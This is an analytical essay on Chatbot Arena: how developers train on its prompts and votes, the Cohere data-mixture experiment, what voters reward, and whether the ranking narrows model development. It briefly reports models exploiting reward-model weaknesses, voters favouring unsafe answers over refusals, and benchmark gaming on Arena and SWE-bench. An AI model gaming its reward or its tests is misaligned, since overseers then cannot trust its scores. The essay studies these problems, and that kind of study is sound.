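Later reports describe similar methods. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the Nano model's data for this stage, including the Arena battles. For its largest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia took prompts from Arena and WildChat, sampled several answers to each from the Chinese model GLM-5, and used a reward model to pick the best for fine-tuning. If that reward model was trained partly on Arena votes, as the Nano model's was, voters' preferences also influenced which answers the Ultra model imitated. *Nemotron 3.5 Super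 and Lightning* (October 2026) reports largely the same method for chat data, with answers from more recent models.

*R-Align* (2026), a study of reward models that explain their judgments, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts from Arena's released battles. One of its eight benchmarks was Arena-Hard-v2, whose prompts also come from Arena, so a gain there would be weaker evidence of general improvement than a gain on the other seven.

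Such recipes make it hard to tell how much the Arena data contributed. The finished Nano model scored 67.7 on Arena-Hard-v2, ten points more than a Qwen3 model of the same size. On Multi-Challenge, which tests longer conversations, it scored 38.5 and the Qwen3 model scored 44.8. Tuning to Arena's mostly single-prompt battles could explain this pattern, but the two models differ in many other ways. Isolating the effect of the Arena data would require comparing the Nano model with a version trained without that data.

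Nvidia's reports also say nothing about how OpenAI or Google uses the much larger supply of prompts that reaches their servers.

### Simulating Arena with an AI judge

A developer can also imitate Arena and have a machine cast the votes. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this at Microsoft in *Arena Learning*. They complained that most models couldn't get onto Arena and that outsiders could obtain at most 10% of its chat data.

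They gathered 276,000 English prompts from public collections, including data released from Arena, and split them into nine parts. After training a first version of their model, WizardLM-β, on 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, they ran three rounds of simulated battles against stronger models. Llama-3-70B judged each battle twice, with the answers in both orders, because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Each round had three stages:

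1. WizardLM-β battled the other models. Wherever it lost, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the winner's answer.
2. The new version battled on fresh prompts, and they trained it directly on the pairs of winning and losing answers.
3. The next version battled again. They used these pairs to train a reward model, then used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

Suppose WizardLM-β is asked to explain a mortgage and loses the battle because its answer leaves out the interest. In the first stage of training it learns to imitate the better explanation, and in later stages it also learns from the contrast between good and bad answers.

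Luo and colleagues estimated that 16 graphics processors could simulate a million battles in nine days, while Arena had needed about a year to collect a million votes. They reported significant improvements after every round and credited the method with much of the success of Microsoft's WizardLM-2.

WizardLM-β's developers built a test of 2,000 prompts to measure its progress. Half covered a wide range of topics, and half were prompts that GPT-4 had rated as especially difficult. The test's rankings were 98.79% consistent with Arena's English ranking, by the developers' own measure. But Llama-3-70B judged both the training battles and the test, so WizardLM-β could gain points by learning to give answers that Llama-3-70B rated highly. The high agreement with Arena doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on popular models from many developers, most of which hadn't been trained on Llama-3-70B's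 choices.

### Three models with different amounts of Arena data

In the most direct test of what Arena data adds, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the seven-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command family. Examples from Arena battles made up none of the training data for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code. Each copy trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps with a batch size of 128.

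They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team selected from the site, favouring those that call for specialist knowledge, complex reasoning or problem-solving. On each prompt, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects.

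| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Relative gain | Gap to Llama in rating points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | – | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 81.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112.3% | −1 | 65.9% |

(The rating points come from putting the win rates through Arena's formula. They are not Arena scores.)

Most of the benefit came from the first 30%, which closed 154 rating points of the gap, while the next 40% closed about 50. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on the difference between two win rates is about six percentage points, so the 7.2-percentage-point gain from 30% to 70% is probably real but could be much smaller. The jump from 23.5% to 42.7% is far too large to come from the choice of test prompts. Singh and colleagues trained each mixture only once, though, and two training runs on the same data can give somewhat different results.

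### What the 112% means

The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain as "up to 112%". This is a relative gain in win rate:

$$\frac{49.9 - 23.5}{23.5} \approx 1.12$$

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, which only brought the model level with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 112% figure is the relative increase in that win rate, not a measure of how much the model improved overall.

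A relative gain also depends heavily on the choice of opponent. The improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 204 rating points. Against a much stronger opponent, the same gain in points might have raised the win rate from 5% to 14.6%, a relative gain of 192%. Against an opponent that the model already matched before training on Arena data, it would have raised the win rate from 50% to 76%, a relative gain of 53%. Rating points are a better summary because they don't vary with the opponent in this way.

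Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they didn't search for the best mixture or training settings, and because some companies have far more Arena data than Cohere. Both points are fair, but the estimate is not a safe lower bound for the companies at the top of the ranking. Singh and colleagues started with a model that was weak at this kind of task, losing to Llama more than three times out of four. A company whose model already answers difficult requests well has less to gain from another 100,000 examples.

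### From Arena-Hard to Arena

Arena objected that the experiment measured performance on Arena-Hard rather than on Arena itself. Arena-Hard is a static set of only 500 prompts, scored by an AI judge with no human labels. Arena concluded that the evidence doesn't support a claim of a 112% gain on the site.

The paper's abstract claims the 112% gain only for Arena-Hard. Its introduction goes further and estimates that training on Arena data can significantly improve a model's ranking, but nobody has tested this directly.

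Still, Arena is dismissing a test that its own team designed to predict its rankings. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and the human rankings, though the figure depends on the method and the models. Luo and colleagues found that their own test agreed with Arena noticeably better than Arena-Hard did. If high Arena-Hard scores usually go with high Arena ranks, a large improvement on Arena-Hard is at least some reason to expect a higher rank.

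But a strong correlation across models doesn't guarantee that an improvement from training will carry over. The correlation comes mostly from large differences in general ability between models, and training on Arena data may change something narrower. Similarly, pupils who do well in a practice exam usually do well in the real one, because both measure how much they know, but a pupil who memorises the style of the practice exam may raise their practice mark much more than their real one.

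The use of GPT-4o as the judge adds to this doubt. OpenAI's models made up about a fifth of all appearances on Arena, so the Arena training data probably included many of their answers. A model that learned to write like them may have scored higher with GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model, than it would with people.

Arena-Hard also differs from ordinary Arena traffic in that all its prompts are difficult and in English. By early 2025, nearly half of Arena's prompts were in other languages, and many of its English prompts are easy. These differences could make the gain on the live site smaller than on Arena-Hard, or larger if training on Arena data helps most with casual requests.

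Cohere could have tested this directly with little extra effort by entering these three models in Arena, where it was already entering private variants in March 2025. With 1,000 votes each, a 50-point difference between two of them would have been clear. Even if only a quarter of the 204 points carried over, the gain would be about 50 points, several times the 11 points that Arena attributes to luck in private testing.

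### Did the models lose anything?

Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU results that the gains are "highly specific" and don't lead to broader improvement, but the evidence for this is weak.

The MMLU decline doesn't grow with the amount of Arena data. The model trained with 30% Arena data scored 2.1 points below the one trained without any, but the model with 70% scored only 0.6 points below. If Arena data were causing the decline, the model with 70% should have scored lowest, so ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely explanation.

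MMLU is also a poor measure of lost usefulness. Its four-option multiple-choice questions mostly test knowledge that a model picks up before post-training, so fine-tuning on almost any collection of conversations would barely change the score. A model could become much worse at summarising contracts, or start padding every answer with flattery, and still score about the same.

It would be better to test the models on the tasks that the Arena data displaced, where any harm from the extra Arena data would probably have appeared. All three models saw the same number of examples, so the one with 70% Arena data saw less than a third as many of Cohere's maths, code and multilingual examples as the model with no Arena data. Tests on everyday requests from people who don't use Arena would help too.

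The experiment also did not compare the Arena data with other real conversations. The Arena examples differ from Cohere's collection in at least three ways: the prompts come from Arena's visitors, they are open-ended requests from real people, and the answers come from many different models, some much stronger than a seven-billion-parameter model. Any of these differences could have caused the improvement.

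A fourth model with 70% of its examples from WildChat would help to separate the effect of Arena's data from that of real chat in general. If it won 48% of the time on Arena-Hard, nearly all the gain would come from training on real chat of any kind. If it won 30%, about 20 points of the gain would be specific to Arena. A fifth model could train on Arena's prompts with new answers from a single strong model, which would show how much the original answers mattered. Nvidia's engineers drew chat prompts from both Arena and WildChat, which suggests that they saw the two as similar sources, though they may simply have wanted variety.

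Arena data probably helps a weak model a great deal with difficult chat prompts. We don't yet know whether it helps more than other good chat data, or how much it hurts performance on other tasks. The companies with the most prompts could easily find out, since they can train models on many data mixtures and test them on their own customers' requests.

### What voters reward besides helpfulness

The votes provide clearer evidence of a drawback. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a way to find what people reward in preference data without deciding in advance what to look for. They applied it to seven datasets, including Arena's public releases of 100,000 and 140,000 battles.

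The method converts both answers in a battle into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 recurring features, using only about four for each pair. A language model is given pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "refuses user's request". Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't fit.

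The last step estimates how each feature relates to the votes:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more of feature *j* answer A has than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Including $\ell$ separates out the effect of length, much as style control does.

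The largest effect on Arena was a penalty for refusals:

| Feature of the answer | How often it occurs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 points |
| No sexual or intimate roleplay or description | 9% | −14 points |
| Refuses the user's request | 16% | −31 points |

A change of −31 points means that a refusal beats a compliant answer of the same length only about 35% of the time. The paid workers who judged answers in Anthropic's dataset had the opposite preference, and answers that complied with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points.

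When Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, they found models correctly declining toxic requests while their opponents often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Voters may have good reason to punish other refusals, such as when a chatbot won't explain how to kill a process on a computer.

On Arena, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who asks two anonymous models for an explicit story will probably vote for the one that writes it. That vote accurately reflects what the person wanted, but a developer may not want to train its model on it.

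Movva and colleagues' percentages describe only subjective English requests. They removed prompts in other languages. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness would probably decide most of those votes. The short descriptions of the features are also inexact. A separate check found explicit refusals in only 8.8% of the battles, so the 16% must include milder cases. The method finds correlations, so it can't prove that refusing caused the losses. This matters less for training, because a reward model will learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

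### How a reward model magnifies a preference

Movva and colleagues also trained a small reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which reward models pick the best of several answers. The model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, because it had learned to score unsafe answers above safe ones.

The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 battles where the refusal feature was strongest. After 1,000 swaps, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, still less than half, with no measurable loss in the other categories, which include maths and following instructions. This suggests that a small number of votes caused most of the damage to safety accuracy.

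This experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with it would behave. Movva and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ivison and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning with Arena's votes made models less safe.

A rough calculation shows how training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers but charges the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour. If training runs to its ideal end point, the new probability of answer *a* is

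$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's number and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a bulleted answer to a plain one, and the model starts by writing each kind half the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it will end up writing bullets 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it will do so 98% of the time, even though 40% of voters preferred plain text. The same arithmetic applied to refusals would make a model comply with nearly everything.

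Real training usually stops earlier and includes data with opposing preferences. Nvidia mixed synthetic safety examples with its Arena votes, which presumably offset some of the voters' dislike of refusals. However, Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets with opposite preferences can affect a model in unexpected ways, because standard methods don't account for the disagreement.

Nvidia also had to restrain length, so it gave a bonus to answers and reasoning that were shorter than in other attempts at the same prompt. For answers and reasoning separately, the bonus put the shortest attempt half a point above the longest on the five-point scale, and the shortest could get another half point if its quality was high enough. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. Most of the extra length had been in the model's private reasoning,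 which was never shown to the reward model, so the drop doesn't show that Nvidia removed the influence of voters' preference for long answers.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that as models grow more capable, they increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller than the model it scores. Nvidia responded by building a reward model from the Ultra model. It also made the reward model follow written principles, so that engineers could change what it rewarded without retraining it.

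A developer that resists these preferences can lose points on Arena. Movva and colleagues swapped the votes in the unsafe battles and recalculated the ratings of 30 models, 16 of which moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Because the calculation left out maths, coding and other objective questions, the preferences would have a smaller effect on the full ranking, but they would still favour models that refuse less.

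## Whether the loop narrows model development

Arena's harsher critics think it makes models lopsided, with too much skill at the requests its volunteers like to send and too little at everything else. For Arena's loop to have that effect, four things have to be true:

1. Arena's prompts differ from what people ask chatbots elsewhere.
2. Developers give those prompts weight when they decide what to improve and what to release.
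3. The effort costs something elsewhere, because models get worse at other tasks or improve less than they could have.
4. The resulting models change who visits Arena or what visitors ask.

If only the first three hold, developers are tuning their models to a particular crowd. The fourth makes this a loop, because today's models influence which prompts shape later ones.

Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that unequal testing and data "result in overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics", but in their introduction they say only that companies "may be overfitting". The cautious version fits their evidence better. They measured who received Arena's data and how such data affected a small Cohere model, but they didn't check whether any leading company's models had lost abilities. They also found that companies with more models and more battles on Arena tend to score higher. But companies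 that build better models can usually afford to enter more of them, so this pattern would probably appear even if nobody overfitted.

### A third of the votes concern software

Arena's prompts still looked unusual in late 2026. On 22 November, the text ranking of Arena (2026) contained 9,241,799 votes, including 3,086,586 (33%) under software and IT services. Technology and software made up 5.3% of the everyday conversations in *ThoughtTrace*.

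The two sources define their categories differently, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. The 33% also doesn't just reflect Arena's early years. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, put Arena's total at just over 3.5 million votes in September 2025, so roughly 60% of the text votes were probably cast after that.

Whether this mix suits a developer depends on its customers. A company that sells mainly to programmers might find too little code in Arena's prompts. The first link is therefore fairly well supported for everyday use, but outsiders can't check it against any company's own traffic.

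Andrej Karpathy wanted a ranking based on work that people need done. In a comment reproduced in Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), he suggested OpenRouter, a service where people and companies can easily switch between models from different developers. Karpathy argued that its customers have "real use cases (not toy problems or puzzles)" and good reasons to choose carefully, so each choice is a vote for some combination of ability and price. He thought such a ranking would be very difficult to game.

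At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led OpenRouter's monthly table with 1.21 trillion tokens, although Willison found it in 20th place on Arena. The next two models on OpenRouter, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, were small and cheap. So OpenRouter's users, who had different tasks from Arena's volunteers and paid for the models they used, produced a very different ranking.

OpenRouter's ranking isn't necessarily right either. It counts tokens, which gives extra weight to long documents and wordy models, and Willison pointed out that one large customer could move the ranking by switching models. OpenRouter's customers are also self-selected, like Arena's visitors. Karpathy said that OpenRouter didn't yet have enough use, or enough variety of use, and expected that Arena could keep improving too.

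### Why developers care about the ranking

Developers give Arena some weight. According to ZDNet Korea, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro at a Google event in May 2025 by announcing that it ranked first in every Arena category. LMArena itself has said that votes have changed how companies train and choose models.

In *Gaming the Arena* (2025), Sam Hind, a media researcher at the University of Manchester, attributes this interest and the spread of such contests, which he calls "arena-ization", to a desire to capture attention both inside and outside the AI community. Companies need that attention, he argues, to expand and sell their products. He calls developers' attempts to win it through the ranking "arena gaming".

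An AI-assisted article in ZDNet Korea summarises three of Hind's worries. Developers may concentrate on narrowly beating the leading model instead of building something more useful. A single number may be used to represent complicated problems. Collecting people's preferences may become a central aim of the industry, much as newspapers pursue circulation and television channels pursue ratings.

Hind's argument would apply even if Arena's prompts came from a perfect sample of the public. Competition for small leads would still favour improvements that people notice when they compare two answers for a minute. An improvement that helps people over a month of work would raise a model's rank less. Hind's study of how the platform works and how people use it can reveal such an incentive, but it can't measure how much engineering effort goes into responding to it.

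The time it takes to collect votes also limits how closely developers can follow them. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of models that make images, calls arena rankings the de facto gold standard for comparing models overall, but says they are too slow to guide development because every data point requires a human vote. An engineer who tries twenty small changes in a week can't wait for thousands of votes on each. She can use a reward model trained on earlier votes instead, as Nvidia did, but many of her daily decisions will depend on other tests. So the second link holds for launches and publicity, and probably for choosing between finished candidates, but it is much less certain for most development work.

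### What a gain on Arena can cost

Suppose a developer is considering a change that makes a model's answers to short questions 6 points better, on some scale of quality, and its work on long documents 4 points worse. If 70% of Arena's prompts are short questions and 30% involve long documents, the average on Arena changes by

$$0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 4 = +3.0$$

In an office where only 20% of requests are short questions and 80% involve long documents, it changes by

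$$0.2 \times 6 - 0.8 \times 4 = -2.0$$

The same change helps people when short questions make up more than 40% of their requests and harms them when the share is lower.

Many changes can improve a model's Arena results without directly harming other users. A stronger base model may do better on both Arena prompts and other work, and a developer can sometimes fix a fault in short answers without changing anything else. The developer can also keep two versions of a model and give each customer the suitable one.

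There may still be a cost in time, because engineers who work on one improvement aren't working on another. The table compares the change above with two others:

| Change | Short questions | Long documents | Arena's average | The office's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −4 | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| B | +6 | 0 | +4.2 | +1.2 |
| C | +2 | +3 | +2.3 | +2.8 |

If the team has time for only one change and decides by Arena's average, it will pick B over C. Change B makes nobody worse off, but the office will gain 1.6 points less than it could have. This kind of narrowing is hard to detect from outside because every new model is at least as good as the last at everything.

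There is little evidence from real models. The fine-tuning experiment by Singh and colleagues couldn't settle whether extra Arena data made the models worse at other tasks. Meta released a version of Maverick without the tuning that had lifted its Arena rank, which suggests that the company saw drawbacks in the tuning, since otherwise it would have had good reason to release the tuned version. This is only an inference, because Meta published no comparison of the two versions on other tasks.

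### How an average steers developers

A developer can specialise without meaning to, simply by keeping whichever changes raise its score. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated this process at Google DeepMind. They gave each model a number for its ability in each of several independent skills, and each prompt a set of weights, adding up to one, for how much it calls on each skill. Model *i*'s advantage over model *j* on a prompt is

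$$u = \sum_k p_k \, (m_{i,k} - m_{j,k})$$

where $p_k$ is the prompt's weight on skill *k*, and $m_{i,k}$ and $m_{j,k}$ are the two models' abilities in it.

At each step, the simulation built a new model from random improvements, chosen so that it ranked first. The rating reflects performance averaged over all prompts, so one extra unit of a skill adds that skill's average weight to the score. If four skills have average weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a unit of the first adds 0.4 and a unit of the last adds 0.1. A developer trying to raise the score will therefore keep working on the first skill.

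Liu and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly a model's ability was spread across skills. A model with four equal skills has an entropy of 2 bits, while one with 70% of its ability in one skill and 10% in each of the others has about 1.36. Entropy consistently fell across 32 runs, and the models improved mainly in the skills that happened to be over-represented in the original prompts.

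In a second version of the simulation, the prompts changed too. After each new model, Liu and colleagues generated 64 random prompts and added the one that best separated the existing models. Arena's team chose the prompts for Arena-Hard in a similar way. The narrowing got worse because the models differed most in the skill they had been competing on, so prompts about that skill separated them best. A developer testing on such a set would see even more reason to work on the same skill.

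The simulation shows how narrowing could happen, but several of its assumptions make narrowing likely. Every random improvement has the same total size, so a larger gain in one skill always means a smaller gain in another. The simulated developers aim only for a higher rating. A unit of skill is always worth the same amount, however good the model already is.

The last assumption matters most. In practice, a model that already answers nearly every simple coding question correctly has little left to gain from them. Suppose that the value of each skill rises with the logarithm of the ability, so that every doubling is worth the same. A developer with a fixed amount of effort then does best by maximising

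$$\sum_k \bar{p}_k \ln m_k$$

where $\bar{p}_k$ is the average weight of skill *k*. The solution is to divide the effort in proportion to the weights. With the weights above, the developer would spend 40% on the first skill and 10% on the last, instead of everything on the first, and the model's entropy would be 1.85 bits, not far below the maximum of 2. Models would still lean towards Arena's mix, but not nearly as far as in the simulation.

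Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rerun the development of real language models to isolate the effect of rankings. That is a good reason to simulate, but it also means that we can infer little about real companies from the size of the simulated effect.

### What repeated prompts do to a ranking

Liu and colleagues also tested real prompts. They took the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with answers from 17 language models, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro compare the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first based on its own comparisons, though Liu and colleagues warn against treating this as an objective assessment. They then added up to 500 copies of prompts on which it had done badly. After 250 copies, it had fallen a long way in the ordinary ranking, even though all the models' answers were the same as before.

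If a model wins 60% of its battles on 500 prompts and 20% on another 250 that are copies, its overall win rate is under 47%. The copies move it from about 70 rating points ahead of a typical opponent to about 23 behind.

Liu and colleagues proposed a rating that resists such copies. They treat evaluation as a game in which one player picks a prompt, a second (the "king") picks a model, and a third (the "rebel") picks a rival model. The prompt player gains when one answer is clearly better than the other, while the king and the rebel each want their own model to win. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone, and rate each model by how it would do against the other players' equilibrium choices.

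A copy of an existing prompt gives the prompt player no new option, so with a suitable way of choosing among equilibria, the original and its copies share the influence the original had alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first in the equilibrium rating even with 500 copies. When the simulated developers tried to raise their models' equilibrium ratings instead of their ordinary ones, the models improved at one skill after another and stayed well-rounded.

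But repetition on Arena can also reflect what many people need. If ten thousand people want help with a complaint to a landlord, counting their requests as one would discard that information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes runs against the spirit of voting theory. Removing copies makes most sense where a script or a fashionable riddle caused the repetition, but an equilibrium rating can't distinguish those copies from repeated requests like the landlord complaints.

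### When models change their own test

The theory behind the fourth link comes from research on predictions that affect what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, so the bank's model has changed the outcome it was meant to predict.

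Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once somebody uses a model with settings $\theta$. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)} \left[ \ell(Z; \theta) \right]$$

The next model is the one with the smallest average error $\ell$ on the data that the current model brought about. If retraining returns the same model, that model is "performatively stable".

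They illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose heads would come up 60% of the time if forecasts had no effect, and each percentage point in the forecast above 50% adds 0.2 points to the true chance. A forecast of 60% raises the chance to 62%, updating the forecast to 62% raises it to 62.4%, and repeated updates settle at 62.5%. The forecast with the smallest overall error is about 66.7%. It slightly overstates the chance of heads, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

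Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the error function, it reaches a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. If the data respond too sharply, retraining may alternate between models forever. In one of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1.

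For Arena, $\theta$ would be a chatbot and $D(\theta)$ the mix of prompts that arrives once people can use it. Imagine four kinds of request, one of them coding. If the developer gives each kind 25% of its effort, coding makes up 40% of the prompts. The developer instead matches its effort to the prompts it sees, and better coding attracts more programmers. The share of coding prompts after the next round is then

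$$c_{t+1} = 0.40 + k \, (c_t - 0.25)$$

where $k$ is how strongly the visitors respond. With $k = 0.5$, coding rises from 40% of the prompts to 47.5%, then to about 51%, and settles at 55%. With $k = 0.1$, it settles just below 42%.

At the stable point, the developer's training matches its test exactly, and the model looks well suited to its users, partly because people with other needs now send a smaller share of the prompts. In the first case the loop does a lot of damage, while in the second it adds almost nothing to one-way tuning. Nobody has published an estimate of $k$ for Arena. It is probably small for a single model among hundreds, but it could be larger if the whole industry moves in the same direction.

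The theory also fits Arena only loosely. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times would produce the same data, but Arena's mix of prompts depends on every developer's models, the news, and the changes Arena makes to its website.

### What changes the mix of visitors

Model launches bring people to Arena. Traffic jumped, for example, after a new OpenAI model appeared in August 2024. Google's "Nano Banana" test a year later could be a much better case to study, because a popular image model should attract people who want pictures. Comparing text prompts from the weeks before and after the test would show whether those newcomers also changed what the text models had to answer.

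A surge like this is only part of the fourth link. To complete it, models would have to change the mix for long enough to influence training, and in a direction that depends on what the models are good at. A crowd that comes for a famous name and leaves after a week would meet neither condition.

Arena's own decisions seem to have had clearer effects, such as the surge in Chinese prompts after it introduced a Chinese ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began in March 2026 to turn 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor picks a model by name, into battles between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May it started counting votes from these battles in its rankings. These votes include the earlier conversation and tend to involve longer questions, harder prompts, coding and detailed instructions.

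After that change, the models that attract the most direct chats also influence which conversations enter the ranking, because people come to talk to a particular model. Arena found that votes favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier messages. It estimated this advantage and removed it from the scores, but that doesn't change which requests the popular models attracted.

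*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) borrows terms for these degrees of influence from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied financial markets. A model has "generic" performativity if people use it, "effective" performativity if it changes what they do, and "Barnesian" performativity if it makes the world more like the model. The standard example of Barnesian performativity is a formula for pricing options that became more accurate as traders adopted it.

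Arena's ranking has the first kind, since companies quote it. It has had the second at least once, when Meta tuned a version of Maverick to please voters. The third would require that using models tuned on Arena led people elsewhere to ask the kinds of things Arena's visitors ask, or to like the kinds of answers they like. That is conceivable, since people adapt to their tools, but no study of Arena's prompts or votes has tested it, so the fourth link is the weakest in the chain.

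### Arena's case for live prompts

Arena argues that live prompts resist overfitting because nobody can study them in advance. Singh and colleagues partly agree. They write that such a test can, in principle, keep up with models' abilities and reveal uses that developers hadn't imagined. They also said in slides for NeurIPS that large evaluations by users can be valuable if "done right".

A developer can still learn the general mix of prompts, but this is less useful if the mix keeps changing. Change A, for example, gained 3.0 points when short questions made up 70% of the prompts. If longer requests became more common and that share fell to 35%, the same change would instead lose 0.5 points. A company that had spent months on it would have tuned its model to an outdated mix.

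Votes from direct chats should help with this, since the voters may have been in the middle of a task when the battle began. These votes also add more code to a ranking that already has a lot of it. This probably makes the ranking reflect use at work more and everyday use less, so whether Arena counts as broader depends on who the models are for.

Arena is also no longer a single test. It launched a ranking for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps) in June 2026 and one for building complete web applications in July. The agent ranking uses signs such as whether people download the files a model produces, how often they object and how often they try again. Landgrebe and Smith complain in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive models are "to typical users on typical queries" rather than how well they do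 long tasks with real consequences. This criticism fits many two-answer battles, but it applies much less to a ranking built on long agent sessions.

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that human-level AI is impossible, base the complaint on the findings of Singh and colleagues, not their own measurements. Their wording also fits poorly with the narrowing claim, because if Arena's users and queries were typical, tuning for them would help most people.

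### Rankings that disagree

One of the most capable models of autumn 2026 was missing from the top ten of Arena's text ranking, which suggests that the ranking does not dominate model development. In September, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, with a score of 167. Arena added it to the text ranking on 11 September, but the top ten for 5–11 October contained seven models from Anthropic, two from Google, one from Meta and none from OpenAI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

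Astra did much better in Arena's other rankings that week, as IT之家 reported:

| Model | Text | Web development | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1st | 9th | 8th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2nd (High) | 1st (Max) | 1st (Max) |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | Below 10th | 2nd | 3rd |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | Below 10th | 7th | 10th |

("High" and "Max" are settings for how much a model thinks before it answers.)

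By 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead in the text ranking with 1,527 points. The top 15 included eight models from Anthropic, four from Google and three from Meta, but still none from OpenAI. Among older OpenAI models, a version of GPT-4o made for ChatGPT in March 2025 ranked 101st, ahead of the later GPT-5 (High) at 113th.

OpenAI has evidently either not done everything it could to climb the text ranking or tried and failed. The first seems more likely, since one of its chat models once reached second place. Anthropic has also released a newer flagship that ranks below an older one. Claude Opus 5 joined the text ranking in July but was outside the top 15 in November, while the earlier Opus 4.6 was seventh. If Anthropic had put Arena's text voters first, it would probably have worked harder on Opus 5's answers to their prompts or delayed its release.

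Claude Opus 5.5 is better evidence on whether pleasing Arena's voters makes a model worse at other tasks. It was first or second in all three rankings, so a model can please text voters without falling behind at web development or agent tasks. That would be very difficult if the trade-off were severe. There could still be a mild trade-off, since nobody knows how good Opus 5.5 would have been at coding if Anthropic had ignored chat.

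Astra isn't necessarily bad at conversation. Only 34 points separated the first and fifteenth models in the November text ranking, so the fifteenth should win about 45% of its battles against the first. Astra could be just below fifteenth place. The gaps are much larger in web development, where 139 points separated first place from tenth in October. Epoch's index also isn't a neutral standard of usefulness, because it depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

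The disagreement supports the critics' view that Arena's text ranking measures something other than general ability. It also helps Arena's defenders, because it suggests that the ranking has limited influence on the leading companies. If companies are willing to neglect the ranking, it can't do much to narrow their models.

### Other tests have the same problem

A developer that neglects Arena may be tuning for another benchmark instead. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of generated text, describes attempts to game both Arena and SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. He cites Alejandro Cuadron, who ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower results than OpenAI had reported. Reiter says OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparisons with other models meaningless.

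In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on that test. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to prevent this, leading models scored about 23%, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. Part of the gap is because the newer problems are longer and harder.

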